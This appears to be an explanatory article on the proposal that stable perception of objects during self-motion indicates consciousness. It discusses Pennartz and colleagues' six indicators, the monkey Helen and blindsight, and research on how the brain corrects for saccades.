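# Stable perception of objects during self-motion as an indicator of consciousness

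## What is the stability indicator, and where does it come from?

The stability indicator is the proposal that behaviour showing perceptual stability is evidence of consciousness, whether in an animal, a patient who cannot speak or a machine. Perceptual stability means perceiving stationary objects as staying in place although one's own movements shift their images on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. For example, a person walking round a table sees it stay still even though its image moves across the retina. The proposal comes from the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz and the philosophers Michele Farisco and Kathinka Evers, whose 2019 paper *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* presents it as one of six kinds of evidence.

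Self-motion is any movement of the observer's own eyes, head or body. The eyes make fast jumps, called saccades, several times a second, according to Science of Intelligence's *The ghosts we see*, a short account of research on afterimages. *Sharing the World*, an article on the social side of consciousness, points out that an animal that took the resulting signals at face value would see the world jump about continuously, even while the animal stood still.

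Consciousness here means having subjective experience. Slides from a talk to a committee of the US National Academies give the usual definition, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* (Storm, Klink and colleagues, 2024) calls this phenomenal consciousness and distinguishes it from access consciousness, which is the availability of a content for reasoning, report and the control of action. The distinction matters for any test that relies on behaviour. An animal that reaches for a nut shows that visual information is available to guide its arm, but concluding that the animal experiences the nut requires a further inference.

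Nobody can observe another's experience directly, so every conclusion about whether another system is conscious is an inference. An indicator of consciousness is an observable property that raises the probability that a system is conscious without proving it.

### From features of experience to behaviour

The usual way to find out whether people are conscious of something is to ask them. Seth, Baars and Edelman, in *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*, call accurate report the standard behavioural index, but note that it is hard to apply to other species. They therefore listed more than a dozen further properties, largely concerning the brain. Pennartz and colleagues addressed the same difficulty and extended it to infants, patients who have lost language, and machines. Several earlier lists rested in part on particular theories of how the brain produces consciousness,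 whereas Pennartz and colleagues began by describing what experience is like in a healthy human being and picked out five features.

Experience has qualitative richness, meaning that it comes through distinct senses and, within vision, in distinct respects such as colour, motion and depth. It has situatedness, meaning that subjects find themselves in a situation, with a body located in the surrounding space. It has intentionality, which in philosophy means that it is about something. For example, a person can experience exploding fireworks although nothing in the brain explodes. Experience also has integration, because the elements of a scene form a single whole. The remaining feature is dynamics and stability. Experience changes all the time, but percepts also hold steady for a while, as when an ambiguous line drawing of a cube keeps one orientation before it flips to the other.

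The paper places the example of the table that stays put under dynamics and stability. As we move our eyes and walk through a stable environment, we experience objects as staying in place even though the sensory input constantly changes. The example also involves situatedness, because the body has to have a place among the objects, and integration, which in the paper includes joining visual information across saccades and blinks. Perceptual stability therefore involves several features of ordinary experience at once, which may be why it looked like a promising thing to test.

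Pennartz uses the term "situational survey" for a unified, multisensory representation of one's body and surroundings. He and his colleagues identify conscious experience with having such a survey, and hold that it evolved because it supports complex, planned decisions. The survey is a "best guess" because sensory signals are ambiguous and the brain has to infer what caused them. In doing so, the brain corrects for blinks and saccades that would otherwise disrupt the survey.

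The wider theory is called neurorepresentationalism. *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* summarises its distinctive claim as being that the brain's representational activity itself creates the experience, as a sort of virtual reality. Storm and colleagues, among them Pennartz, treat it and predictive processing (the view that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input) together as one of the five theories they compare. It is still one of several competing theories. Pennartz and colleagues consider their indicators compatible with more than one theory, and for most of the six that seems right. The stability indicator depends more on neurorepresentationalism, because its rationale is that behaviour reflecting a stable world reveals a survey, and that experience consists in such a survey.

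The method that leads from the features to the tests is called an inside-out approach. For stability, the argument is roughly that conscious subjects have a survey in which objects keep their places during self-motion, and that a creature with such a survey can do things in space that a creature reacting to one stimulus at a time cannot. An observer can look for those things from outside, and so watch the creature "act out" its survey. On this approach, features and observable signs do not match one to one, because a feature may show in several kinds of behaviour, each of which may draw on several features.

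### The six indicators

The approach yields six indicators:

- Goal-directed behaviour and model-based learning: the animal acts for the sake of an expected outcome, soon stops when that outcome loses its value (because it has eaten its fill of the food on offer, for example), and builds an internal model with which it can plan.
- Brain anatomy and physiology: it has a cortex and a thalamus, the structures on which conscious experience depends in humans and other primates, or parts that do the same work.
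- Psychometrics and metacognitive judgement: its accuracy in detecting and telling apart stimuli follows curves like the human ones, and it can also judge its own perception, for instance by choosing a "not seen" response.
- Episodic memory: it remembers what happened to it, where and when.
- Illusion and multistable perception: it is subject to illusions, or switches between two readings of an ambiguous figure.
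- Visuospatial behaviour: what it does in space shows a survey that stays stable while its body and eyes move.

The stability indicator is the entry on visuospatial behaviour. In the paper's summary, a stable survey goes together with abilities "such as reaching into non-foveated parts of space" and recognising that objects keep their positions. The fovea is the small central patch of the retina with the sharpest vision, so one behavioural sign is that the subject can reach for things it has not looked at directly. The other is that the subject, after moving about, treats an object it meets again as the same object in the same place. Both signs come from observations of Helen, a rhesus monkey who had lost nearly all of her primary visual cortex and showed neither.

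The two signs test slightly different things. Reaching for an object at the edge of view is evidence of a survey that extends beyond the point of gaze. But someone who picks up a cup while keeping their eyes on a book does not have to allow for self-motion, so such reaching could succeed even in a creature whose world seemed to lurch with every saccade. Only the treatment of a re-encountered object bears on stability in the strict sense. The words "such as" also leave the list open, and there may be better signs.

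### Three claims to keep apart

On the blog of Uppsala's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, Farisco described the indicator more simply, as the ability to perceive objects as stably positioned even when one moves and scans the environment with one's eyes. This definition describes what an observer has to infer but leaves out the behaviour that the observer can see. Three claims are easy to confuse here: that conscious subjects usually have perceptual stability, that perceptual stability requires consciousness, and that behaviour can reveal perceptual stability.

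The least controversial claim is that conscious subjects "typically" perceive immobile objects as stably positioned, as Pennartz and colleagues write. The word "typically" is needed because a person with vertigo sees the room turn and is fully conscious of it. But this claim alone does not support the indicator, since conscious subjects also typically have a heartbeat. If unconscious systems represented immobile objects as stable just as often, finding stability in an animal would be no reason to think the animal conscious.

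The claim that perceptual stability needs consciousness would close that gap, but it is much stronger than anything the paper asserts. The paper says that its five features characterise consciousness, though not necessarily uniquely. It also allows that, for each of the six indicators, someone could probably devise a mechanism that mimics the function without consciousness. The indicator requires only that behaviour of this kind be more common among conscious systems than among unconscious ones. Most of the dispute about the indicator is over whether even this holds, and for which systems.

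Whether behaviour can reveal perceptual stability depends largely on experimental design. An animal may ignore a familiar object because it recognises the smell or has lost interest in objects of that sort, even if it does not perceive the object as stable. Conversely, a paralysed patient may see a stable room but be unable to show it. Because of cases like the patient's, the paper defines consciousness by its sensory character and separates it from the movements and words with which a subject expresses it.

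### Why a graded indicator

Since an unconscious mechanism might imitate any single indicator, Pennartz and colleagues set no threshold and instead look for consistency across indicators. Evidence for several features of experience in the same species raises the probability that some form of consciousness is present. They compare this approach to the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which clinicians score a brain-injured patient's eye opening, speech and movement separately and then add up the scores, and to psychiatric diagnosis, which requires a certain number of symptoms over a minimum period. For animals that score positively across the behavioural indicators, they suggest the label "conscious-like behaviour", modelled on the "episodic-like memory" that researchers ascribe to animals that can't describe what they recall.

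The comparison with the coma scale is only partly apt, as the paper makes clear. The paper offers no points system, and its indicators are large families of behaviour, whereas the coma scale uses elementary responses. The weight of an indicator also varies with the species. Brain anatomy, for example, should count differently for a mammal and for an insect. A further difference seems more serious, which is that doctors can check a coma score against what later happens to the patient, but a consciousness score for a rat has no comparable outcome to check it against. The weights will therefore have to come from argument.

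Farisco, Pennartz and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, applied the framework to patients with disorders of consciousness, the lasting states after brain injury in which awareness is absent, reduced or in doubt. They prefer "indicator" to "criterion" because "criterion" suggests a clear line between conscious and unconscious, and that whoever fails it is unconscious. Even if an ability points to consciousness, there may be no such line, and a patient who lacks the ability may still be conscious. Assuming otherwise could affect the care of patients who may be aware but unable to move.

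This paper repeats the five features and the situational survey almost unchanged, but it classifies the stability indicator inconsistently. A table lists the indicator and illusions as separate items under the heading of acting out one's survey, while the discussion merges the two into a single indicator. According to the paper, the stability indicator's relevance to these patients seems limited unless brain recordings can substitute for the missing behaviour.

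Pennartz's own review of the theory, *What is neurorepresentationalism?* (2022), again lists dynamics and stability as one of five hallmarks of experience. It adds an account of how experience might arise from neural activity, through representations at several levels that together make up wide, multisensory "superinferences". A more recent statement of the same position, *Could we perceive the world differently than we do?* (2026), directly addresses the stability of objects during eye and body movements and considers its function.

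### What perceptual stability is not

Three other abilities resemble perceptual stability closely enough that a test could measure one of them by mistake. One is object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a commentary, describes an experiment on newborn chicks raised in a virtual visual world. The chicks kept acting as if hidden objects still existed, even after seeing thousands of examples to the contrary and none in favour. Perceptual stability, by contrast, concerns objects in plain view while the observer moves, and a creature could have either ability without the other. Pennartz and colleagues do not fully separate the two. When they discuss visuospatial behaviour in birds, they cite ring doves, magpies and grey parrots, which show signs of surprise or anger when an object they are tracking disappears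 and a different one takes its place. This behaviour is evidence of object permanence and gives little support to the stability indicator.

When the head turns, the balance organs of the inner ear drive the eyes the opposite way, so the image on the retina moves less. This vestibulo-ocular reflex makes perception easier, but it runs through the brainstem, and doctors can elicit it in many patients in a coma. Steady eyes are therefore not a sign that someone perceives a stable world. The reflex also could not produce stable perception by itself, because it does not correct for the jumps in the image that saccades cause.

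Memory for places is the hardest of the three to rule out. Rats and mice soon ignore objects that stay in a familiar position and explore an object that someone has moved. They might do so because they perceive a stable scene or because they remember where things were, and Pennartz and colleagues concede that the standard task depends on both. The same problem affects their own sign of stability, because an animal that wanders off and later comes back to an object has lost sight of it in the meantime. If the animal treats the object as new, it may perceive an unstable visual world, or it may have forgotten the object. A cleaner test would keep the object in sight throughout the movement. Pennartz and colleagues ask for more rigorous tests of how animals represent stable objects within a scene they are currently perceiving.

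## What did the monkey Helen show?

Helen, the rhesus monkey who is the source of both behavioural signs in the stability indicator, lived for years with almost no primary visual cortex. This area at the back of the brain, also called V1 or the striate cortex, is the main route by which signals from the eyes reach the rest of the cortex. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who supervised the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey at Cambridge, removed nearly all of it on both sides of Helen's brain. Humphrey's *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (1974) reports on the eight years of intensive study that followed.

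### What Helen lost and regained

The conventional view at the time was that this operation left a monkey practically blind. In *Why a monkey can lose its visual cortex without going blind*, Humphrey recalls that Weiskrantz's monkeys could still distinguish cards by brightness and tell a plain grey card from a checkerboard, but could not identify the position or shape of objects. Humphrey suspected that they could do more, because the operation had left intact a second, evolutionarily older pathway from the eyes to the midbrain. He recorded from single cells in the midbrain of anaesthetised monkeys and found that some responded only to targets in a small region of space. The pathway could therefore carry information about where things are, as it does in fish and frogs.

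When Humphrey first met Helen, a year after her operation, she seemed completely blind. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) describes how he sat and played with her while Weiskrantz was away at a conference, offering her treats whenever she tried to engage with him by sight. Within a few hours she was taking bits of apple from him, and by the end of the week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later, she could run across an arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts, and could catch passing flies.

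Other abilities never came back. Helen could not discriminate shapes in detail, and Bridge and colleagues report in *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* that she could not recognise faces or food. Humphrey concluded that she had permanently lost "focal vision" but kept "ambient vision". Roughly, focal vision is for identifying what one is looking at, and ambient vision is for finding one's way among things. Her recovery was also fragile. When she was upset or frightened, she stumbled about as if in the dark again.

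### The reach and the tape

Pennartz and colleagues draw on two of Humphrey's observations. Unlike a normal monkey, Helen could not reach for an object unless she had just looked straight at it. She could turn her eyes towards something at the edge of view, so her brain had information about its location, but she could not use that information to guide her arm.

In the other observation, Helen tried to pick up a piece of black tape that lay among obstacles on the floor of the arena. She repeatedly wandered off, caught sight of the tape again and tried again to pick it up. Each time, according to Humphrey, she behaved as if she had never come across it before.

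He inferred from this that she saw space in a "self-centered" way. She could locate a thing in relation to herself, but could not place it in a spatial framework that stayed fixed as she moved. Pennartz and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a visual situational survey. They also think Helen had blindsight, so they treat her as a case in which visual experience and a stable visual world were both lost. The indicator generalises from that case. The argument depends on Helen having lacked visual experience and on the tape showing an unstable visual world, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

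### Evidence that such monkeys do not see

Blindsight is the ability to respond to visual stimuli that one reports not seeing, after damage to the primary visual cortex. Weiskrantz coined the term after following up the work on Helen with a human patient, DB, whom surgery had left apparently blind in half of his field of view. Weiskrantz asked DB to guess what he would be seeing if he could see. DB successfully guessed both the location and the shape of objects, and was more surprised by this than anyone else.

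Monkeys cannot tell an experimenter that they see nothing, as DB told Weiskrantz, but in 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found a way to give them a similar option. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) summarises the experiment. The monkeys had lost the striate cortex on one side only, so each had a normal half of the visual field and an affected half. Cowey and Stoerig first confirmed that the monkeys could locate patches of light in the affected half very well. They then used the normal half to train the monkeys to press a separate panel when there was no light. When lights were later presented in the affected half, the monkeys consistently pressed the panel for "no light", much as a human patient might point to a light correctly and deny having seen it.

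This is the best evidence that monkeys like Helen lack visual experience, but it isn't conclusive. Pennartz and colleagues point out that after enough training, a monkey may press the panel out of habit, as a person might answer "yes, I am listening" without listening. A monkey may also choose "not seen" because that response earns more reward. They suggest keeping the rewards equal and testing whether the response is habitual.

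*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* describes an experiment in which monkeys with damage on one side moved their eyes to find a hidden target area, with no need for a "not seen" panel. A visual cue appeared when they found the area. If the cue was in the normal half of the visual field, they stopped searching. If it was in the affected half, they kept searching, although it still helped them learn where the area was. The researchers infer that the monkeys were less confident and that their visual awareness was impaired. That seems reasonable, though a monkey that saw the cue faintly might also have kept searching.

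### Getting about without primary visual cortex

The closest human parallel to Helen is a patient, TN, who lost the primary visual cortex on both sides in two successive strokes. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues told him that a cluttered corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, TN reluctantly agreed to walk down it, and a researcher followed to make sure he did not stumble. He walked around the obstacles. De Gelder told The Scientist, in *Blind man aces obstacle course*, that an intact half of the cortex could not have been compensating, because the damage was on both sides.

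A monkey that Bridge and colleagues call monkey S had probably lacked most of her primary visual cortex since around birth. She leapt easily between the perches of her enclosure, and nobody suspected the damage until she failed to learn visual tasks and had a brain scan. In one task, she had to touch a single coloured character on a screen. She took 33 minutes to complete 40 rewarded trials, whereas other monkeys typically complete close to 100 in 18 to 25 minutes.

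Together with Helen's, these cases show that an animal or a person can move through a cluttered space without normal vision, and in TN's case without reporting any visual experience. A test that counted obstacle avoidance as a sign of a stable visual world would pass all three, but it probably shouldn't, because someone can steer round a chair using the visual input at that moment, without keeping track of where the chair is afterwards. The corridor walk did not test whether TN could keep track of the obstacles in this way.

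Monkey S also complicates the observation about reaching. When people offered her treats, she repeatedly ran past and grabbed them with a sideways reach, instead of stopping to look at them first. If she was reaching for things she hadn't looked at, losing primary visual cortex does not always abolish this ability. However, nobody measured her eye movements, and her brain had had her whole life to adapt, whereas Helen lost her visual cortex as an adult.

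### Is blindsight unconscious or only poor vision?

Some researchers argue that people with blindsight do have some visual experience. Campion, Latto and Smith raised this objection in 1983, and Phillips (2021) develops it at length in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. He argues that these patients see consciously but very poorly, and that they say they see nothing because they are very cautious about what counts as seeing.

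His argument uses signal detection theory, which treats the report of a stimulus as a decision made under noise. On each trial the person receives a signal, and random noise makes its strength vary even when there is no stimulus. Sensitivity, or d′, is the difference between the signal's average strength with and without a stimulus, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The person says "yes" only if the strength exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. But if the task is to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, the person can pick the one with the stronger signal, so caution about saying "yes" no longer matters.

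The effect can be large. If d′ is 2 and the criterion lies 2 standard deviations above the neutral point midway between the two averages, the person will report only about 16% of the stimuli but pick the correct interval about 92% of the time. Phillips notes that the most studied patient, GY, had a criterion of about 2 on this scale when he had to answer yes or no. The same reasoning applies to Cowey and Stoerig's experiment. Locating a light is a forced choice, whereas pressing "no light" is a yes-or-no judgement, so a cautious monkey that saw the light dimly could have produced the same result.

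GY's reports also depend on the question. When researchers asked him to press a key if he saw something, he almost never pressed it for lights in his blind field, but when they asked him to press if he was aware of something, he responded to lights across large parts of that field. In another experiment, GY knew where the stimuli would appear. At two locations, he was right on 98% and 97% of trials and reported awareness on 65% and 62%.

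On the other side, there is evidence that awareness and performance do not always fall together. Weiskrantz describes a task in which GY had to say which way a spot moved and whether he had any experience of it, however slight. As the researchers reduced the contrast, GY's reports of awareness dropped sharply while his accuracy stayed high. With static stimuli, GY was also more sensitive in forced choices than in yes-or-no judgements, even after the necessary mathematical correction, and Yoshida and Isa found the same in macaques. A high criterion alone cannot explain this difference. Phillips answers that the criterion also shifts from trial to trial, which makes yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it is. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that Phillips can explain some of the studies, but doubt that he can explain several key findings together.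 They agree that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that awareness can suffer more than sensitivity does.

Recent observations make it harder to assume that blindsight involves no experience at all. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025), all eight patients reported at least some conscious vision or non-visual sensation in the blind field, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna, in *On the bright side of blindsight* (2024), report that TN could detect coloured objects, especially red ones. He did so slowly and with effort, but said he was fully aware of the colour.

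Humphrey takes a position between the two sides. He still assumes that there was nothing it was like for Helen to see. But on rewatching his old films, he noticed moments when she seemed to hesitate. In one, she comes to an obstacle, leans left, leans right and then goes left. He now thinks that she may have been "cognitively conscious" of what was in front of her, meaning that she could use the information to make choices although it had no felt quality. He suggests that human patients usually deny such access because most have damage on only one side of the brain, and the normal vision on the other side dominates. TN has no normal side, and he comments on what he perceives without being asked, although he says that he has no visual sensations.

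This dispute affects what Helen's failure with the tape means. If she had no visual experience, the failure fits the indicator. If she had dim visual experience, an animal can see consciously and still fail, so the failure is better evidence of how well she saw than of whether she saw consciously. Phillips writes only about humans, so his argument does not settle Helen's case. But it seems safer to say that her visual experience was absent or greatly reduced than that she had none.

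### What else could explain the tape?

Even if Helen had no visual experience, the tape may not show that her visual world was unstable. She was used to finding food on the floor and could not recognise it by sight, so any small patch there may have been worth trying. This can't be the whole explanation, because she would not have needed to recognise the tape if she had known that she had just tried something inedible at that spot.

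But she may have forgotten the tape while it was out of sight, even if she had perceived it as fixed in place while she could see it. Or, as Humphrey suspected, she may still have doubted that she could see, which would have given her a reason to check again.

Humphrey's description of her space as self-centred does not settle this either. Someone can locate a lamp-post only in relation to their own body and still perceive it as stationary, as long as the brain corrects its direction and distance with every step. Helen may have lacked that correction, or she may have had it but lacked a lasting map of the arena. Only a lack of correction would make her visual world unstable in the sense that matters here.

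Another problem is that the operation took away many things at once. A stroke can cost a person both speech and the use of the right hand, but this does not show that speech depends on the hand. Visual experience and a stable visual world might likewise both depend on the primary visual cortex without depending on each other. The operation also left Helen's other senses intact. She could presumably still feel and hear, so the case concerns visual experience, and an observer who concluded from the tape that she was not conscious at all would almost certainly have been wrong.

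Helen's case therefore supports the indicator only weakly, because one monkey cannot establish a general link between stable perception and consciousness. It does show that a monkey can move about and forage well while failing to treat an object as the same thing in the same place, and that this can happen after damage that, in people, removes or greatly reduces reported visual experience. That was a good reason to look for such failures in other animals.

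It would have helped a great deal if Humphrey had added a control comparing two delays of the same length after Helen had tried the tape and given up. In one, Helen would walk around the arena and come back. In the other, she would stay where she was while a screen hid the tape, with food within reach to distract her as much as the walk would. If she had forgotten the tape or could not recognise it, she should have tried it again after both delays. If she tried it again only after the walk, the likely cause would have been her own movement. The tape and the food would have needed to differ clearly in brightness, which monkeys could still judge after the operation, and a normal monkey should have done the same test for comparison.

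Even the clearest result would not have shown what Helen experienced. A patient such as TN could do a version of the same test and also say whether he saw the object and whether it seemed to stay in place.

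## Why does the world seem still when the eyes move?

Helen may have lacked the correction a normal brain makes for the body's own movements. Most of what researchers know about this correction comes from people with normal sight, especially from their saccades, which are frequent and easy to prompt in a laboratory.

*Interaction between Eye Movements and Vision Perception during Saccades* (2014) describes two problems that a saccade creates. While the eye is moving, the image of the scene sweeps across the retina, but people do not see this motion. After the eye lands, every object's image is in a new place on the retina, and the brain has to build one steady scene from a series of snapshots. The stability indicator mostly concerns where objects seem to be after the eye lands.

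The simplest way to work this out is to add two angles:

direction relative to the head = position on the retina + eye position

Position on the retina is the angle between the object and the line of sight. Eye position is the angle between the line of sight and straight ahead. Angles to the right are positive. Suppose that someone looks straight ahead and there is a cup 8 degrees to the right. The sum is 8 + 0 = 8. After a 10-degree saccade to the right, the cup is 2 degrees to the left of the line of sight, and the sum is −2 + 10 = 8. The image has moved by 10 degrees, but the cup's direction relative to the head is the same. (If the head or the whole body moves as well, the sum needs further terms.)

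The sum is right only if the brain registers the eye movement correctly. If it registers 9.5 degrees instead of 10, the result is −2 + 9.5 = 7.5, and the cup should seem to jump half a degree to the left. A jump that size, about the width of the full moon, would be easy to see with still eyes. Legge and Campbell (1981), in *Displacement Detection in Human Vision*, found that people could detect a jump of about 1.5 minutes of arc, a twentieth of that size, when a small spot of light moved in an otherwise empty field. Yet apart from a few patients with brain damage, people do not see objects jump whenever they move their eyes. Either the brain registers eye movements almost perfectly, or something keeps people from noticing the errors.

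### The copy of the command

The brain could tell where the eyes are pointing by sensing the stretch of the eye muscles, or by keeping a copy of the commands it sends to them. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, thought people judge the direction of their gaze by the effort of will they use to move their eyes, which amounts to relying on the command.

Some of the evidence is easy to reproduce. If a person closes one eye and gently presses on the outer corner of the other through the lid, the whole scene appears to move. *Detection of Stimulus Displacements Across Saccades is Capacity-Limited* (Irwin and Robinson, 2015) gives the usual explanation, which goes back to Helmholtz. The finger moves the eye, so the image shifts on the retina without a command to the eye muscles that would account for the shift. In 1983, however, Lawrence Stark and Bruce Bridgeman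 found that if the person keeps looking at a target, the eye muscles resist the finger, so the commands change while the eye hardly turns. In either case, the commands and the retinal image no longer change together, and the person sees a still scene move.

Two groups turned Helmholtz's idea into a theory of the nervous system in 1950. In Germany, *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) based its theory on the behaviour of a hoverfly, *Eristalis*, walking inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned with it, a reflex that helps an insect stay on course. When the cylinder was at rest and the fly turned of its own accord, the stripes also swept across its eyes, but the fly completed the turn without difficulty.

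To test whether the fly was blind while it turned, the researchers twisted its head upside down, so that motion to the left looked like motion to the right. The fly then circled without stopping. It must have seen the stripes as it turned, and because their motion now looked reversed, the reflex drove each turn further instead of opposing it. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt suggested that a normal fly compares what it senses with a copy of the motor command, which they called an efference copy, or with feedback from its body, and reacts only to the difference. In the United States, Roger Sperry independently reached a similar conclusion from fish that swam in circles after he surgically inverted their eyes. He called the signal a corollary discharge.

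The fly experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, recall that Mittelstaedt himself pointed out a year later that the fly needed neither a copy nor feedback from its body. The command to turn could add to the reflex, which would then resist a turn without preventing it. With the head upside down, the reflex would reinforce the turn, so the fly would spin even without a copy or feedback.

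Heisenberg and Wolf's own experiment is more convincing. They glued fruit flies to a device that measured how hard each fly was trying to turn, and they controlled the movement of the panorama around it. While a fly was briefly trying to turn, it did not respond to the image motion that the turn would normally have caused, but it responded vigorously to motion in the opposite direction. If the turning command and the reflex simply added together, the fly should have responded to both.

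A fruit fly can therefore cancel the visual effects of its own turns. This falls well short of perceiving objects as stationary, because the fly may only be suppressing a single steering reflex. But because even fruit flies have corollary discharge, it is poor evidence of consciousness on its own, except to someone who already thinks fruit flies are conscious.

When a person's eye muscles are weakened, the eyes move less than the brain commands. In 1982, Leonard Matin and colleagues partly paralysed volunteers' eye muscles with curare, so the volunteers had to send stronger commands than usual to keep looking at a light off to one side. In the dark, they saw the light displaced in the direction of the extra effort. For example, if the eye was at 10 degrees but the commands would normally have taken it to 15, a light on the line of sight should seem to be at 15 degrees. With the room lights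 on, the volunteers saw the light where it was. The command evidently affects where things seem to be, but a visible room can override it.

### Remapping

Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz traced one route of the corollary discharge in monkeys. It runs from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger saccades, through the thalamus to the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex that helps control gaze. Cells on this route fire before the eyes move, so visual areas have time to prepare for the saccade. Silencing the relay in the thalamus reduces this preparation in cells of the frontal eye field.

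This preparation is called remapping. A cell in a visual area normally responds only to things in one small region, its receptive field, which moves with the eyes. A cell whose receptive field is 2 degrees to the left of the line of sight would usually not respond to the cup at 8 degrees to the right. But just before the 10-degree saccade, it may start to respond, because the saccade is about to bring the cup into its receptive field.

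In 1992, Jean-René Duhamel, Carol Colby and Michael Goldberg reported that some cells in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex, responded to a stimulus before a saccade brought it into their receptive field. Cells also responded when the stimulus had disappeared before the saccade began. Nothing was in the receptive field when the eyes landed, so these cells must have been responding to a stored trace.

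With remapping, the brain can check for stability without working out any direction relative to the head. It can predict where the cup's image will land (8 − 10 = −2) and compare the prediction with the image that arrives. If the two match, the cup has not moved. The error in the earlier example remains. If the brain registers a movement of 9.5 degrees instead of 10, it predicts −1.5, the image arrives at −2, and the discrepancy is again half a degree.

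There is no longer much doubt that remapping occurs. *Pre-saccadic suppression and compensatory cortical distortions support predictive visual remapping* (Xu, Denagamage and colleagues, 2026) lists eight brain areas where researchers have found it. One is the primary visual cortex, where remapping is weaker than in later visual areas such as V2 and V4. But researchers still disagree about what exactly shifts and what the shift is for.

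One challenge came in 2014, when Marc Zirnsak and colleagues reported that receptive fields in the frontal eye field move towards the target of the saccade instead of all shifting by the same amount in the same direction. This crowding round the target would help a monkey analyse what it is about to look at, but it wouldn't preserve the layout of the scene.

Another possibility is that only attention shifts. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) describes an account by Patrick Cavanagh and colleagues in which the brain keeps a few "attention pointers" to important objects. Just before the eyes move, it transfers each pointer to where the object's image will land on the retina. On this view, the brain tracks only those objects and could lose track of where everything else is without our noticing.

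More recent work suggests that some information about what an object looks like also shifts. *The Representation of Stimulus Features during Stable Fixation and Active Vision* reports an experiment in which people saw coarse or fine patterns at various places in the visual field. The researchers worked out which kind people were seeing from EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. When a saccade was imminent, the brain already represented the coarseness of a pattern at the edge of view in anticipation of the input after the saccade. This is hard to explain if the brain transfers only locations. But coarseness is a simple feature, and the experiment does not show that the brain transfers whole objects.

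Xu and colleagues use a computer model to explain how remapping can be accurate. Each cell in the model prefers a place in the visual field and a direction of saccade. The corollary discharge more strongly drives the cells that prefer the direction of the coming saccade, and this imbalance shifts the activity representing an object across the simulated cortex. These preferences make the shift possible but also make it unstable and inaccurate. A general drop in firing before the saccade counteracts these effects.

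The researchers then looked for the same pattern in recordings from 377 cells in area V2 of two macaques. About 43% of the cells responded differently before saccades in the two directions tested, and about 78% fired less than usual before saccades in either direction. The more a cell's firing dropped, the more closely its receptive field followed the direction of the saccade. This supports the model's explanation of accuracy. But the monkeys earned rewards for moving their eyes and holding them steady, and never had to indicate whether anything seemed to move, so the recordings don't show whether accurate remapping makes a scene look still.

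### How large is the error?

Afterimages can be used to measure how much of an eye movement the brain registers. An afterimage, the faint shape left by a bright flash, stays at the same place on the retina. When the eye moves, only the eye-position term of the sum changes, so the afterimage should seem to move with the gaze. If the brain registered only part of the movement, the afterimage should seem to move only that far.

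Richard Schweitzer and colleagues in Berlin measured this shortfall in complete darkness, so that the sight of the room could not correct it. According to Science of Intelligence, the research cluster where they work, participants looked at a flash, which left an afterimage, and then made a saccade to a second light. Once the afterimage was clearly visible, probe lights appeared briefly at known positions, and participants reported whether the afterimage was left of the probe, right of it or in line with it. On average, the afterimage seemed to move about 94% as far as the eyes did.

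For a 10-degree saccade, 94% leaves an error of 0.6 degrees, slightly more than in the example of the cup. The error was systematic and appeared for saccades of different sizes and directions. It did not change when the target of the saccade stayed visible for a moment after the eyes had landed, or when the researchers moved the target slightly to mislead the participants. When the researchers used a procedure that gradually shortens people's saccades, the shifts of the afterimage shortened accordingly. These results suggest that the signal comes from the command to move the eyes rather than from what people see when their eyes land.

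Science of Intelligence suggests that the error is to be expected because natural saccades often fall slightly short of their targets. This explanation seems incomplete, because the 6% shortfall is relative to the movement that the eyes actually make, and a brain that had learned how far its saccades fall short would register that movement. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Ghost in the Machine*, adds that the afterimage shifted by a larger share of the eye movement when saccades fell further short of the target, which would make sense if the signal partly reflected the intended movement.

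The signal's timing is also imperfect. In 2012, Adam Morris and colleagues reported that several cortical areas have information about the new eye position about 100 milliseconds before the eye starts to move, but that this information remains inaccurate until the eye lands. Suppose that a light flashes 8 degrees to the right just before a rightward saccade, when the eye is still at 0 degrees but the brain already registers it at 3. The light should appear at 8 + 3 = 11 degrees, displaced in the direction of the saccade.

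Early experiments found displacements in this direction. Reuther and colleagues explain that the pattern is more complicated, because objects that flash just before a saccade also appear closer to its target than they are. Several objects may even look like one, although people can still tell their colours apart. In everyday life, objects rarely appear for only a few milliseconds just as the eyes move, so people mostly don't notice these errors.

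### Jumps that people miss

People are bad at noticing when a scene jumps during a saccade, an effect researchers call saccadic suppression of displacement. In 1975, Bruce Bridgeman, Derek Hendry and Lawrence Stark asked observers to look back and forth between points in a patterned scene. Sometimes the whole scene jumped to the left or right, and the observers had to indicate whether they saw it. They never detected a jump that came about 10 milliseconds after the start of a saccade if the saccade was at least three times as large as the jump. A 10-degree saccade could therefore hide a jump of more than 3 degrees, so an error of half a degree would easily go unnoticed.

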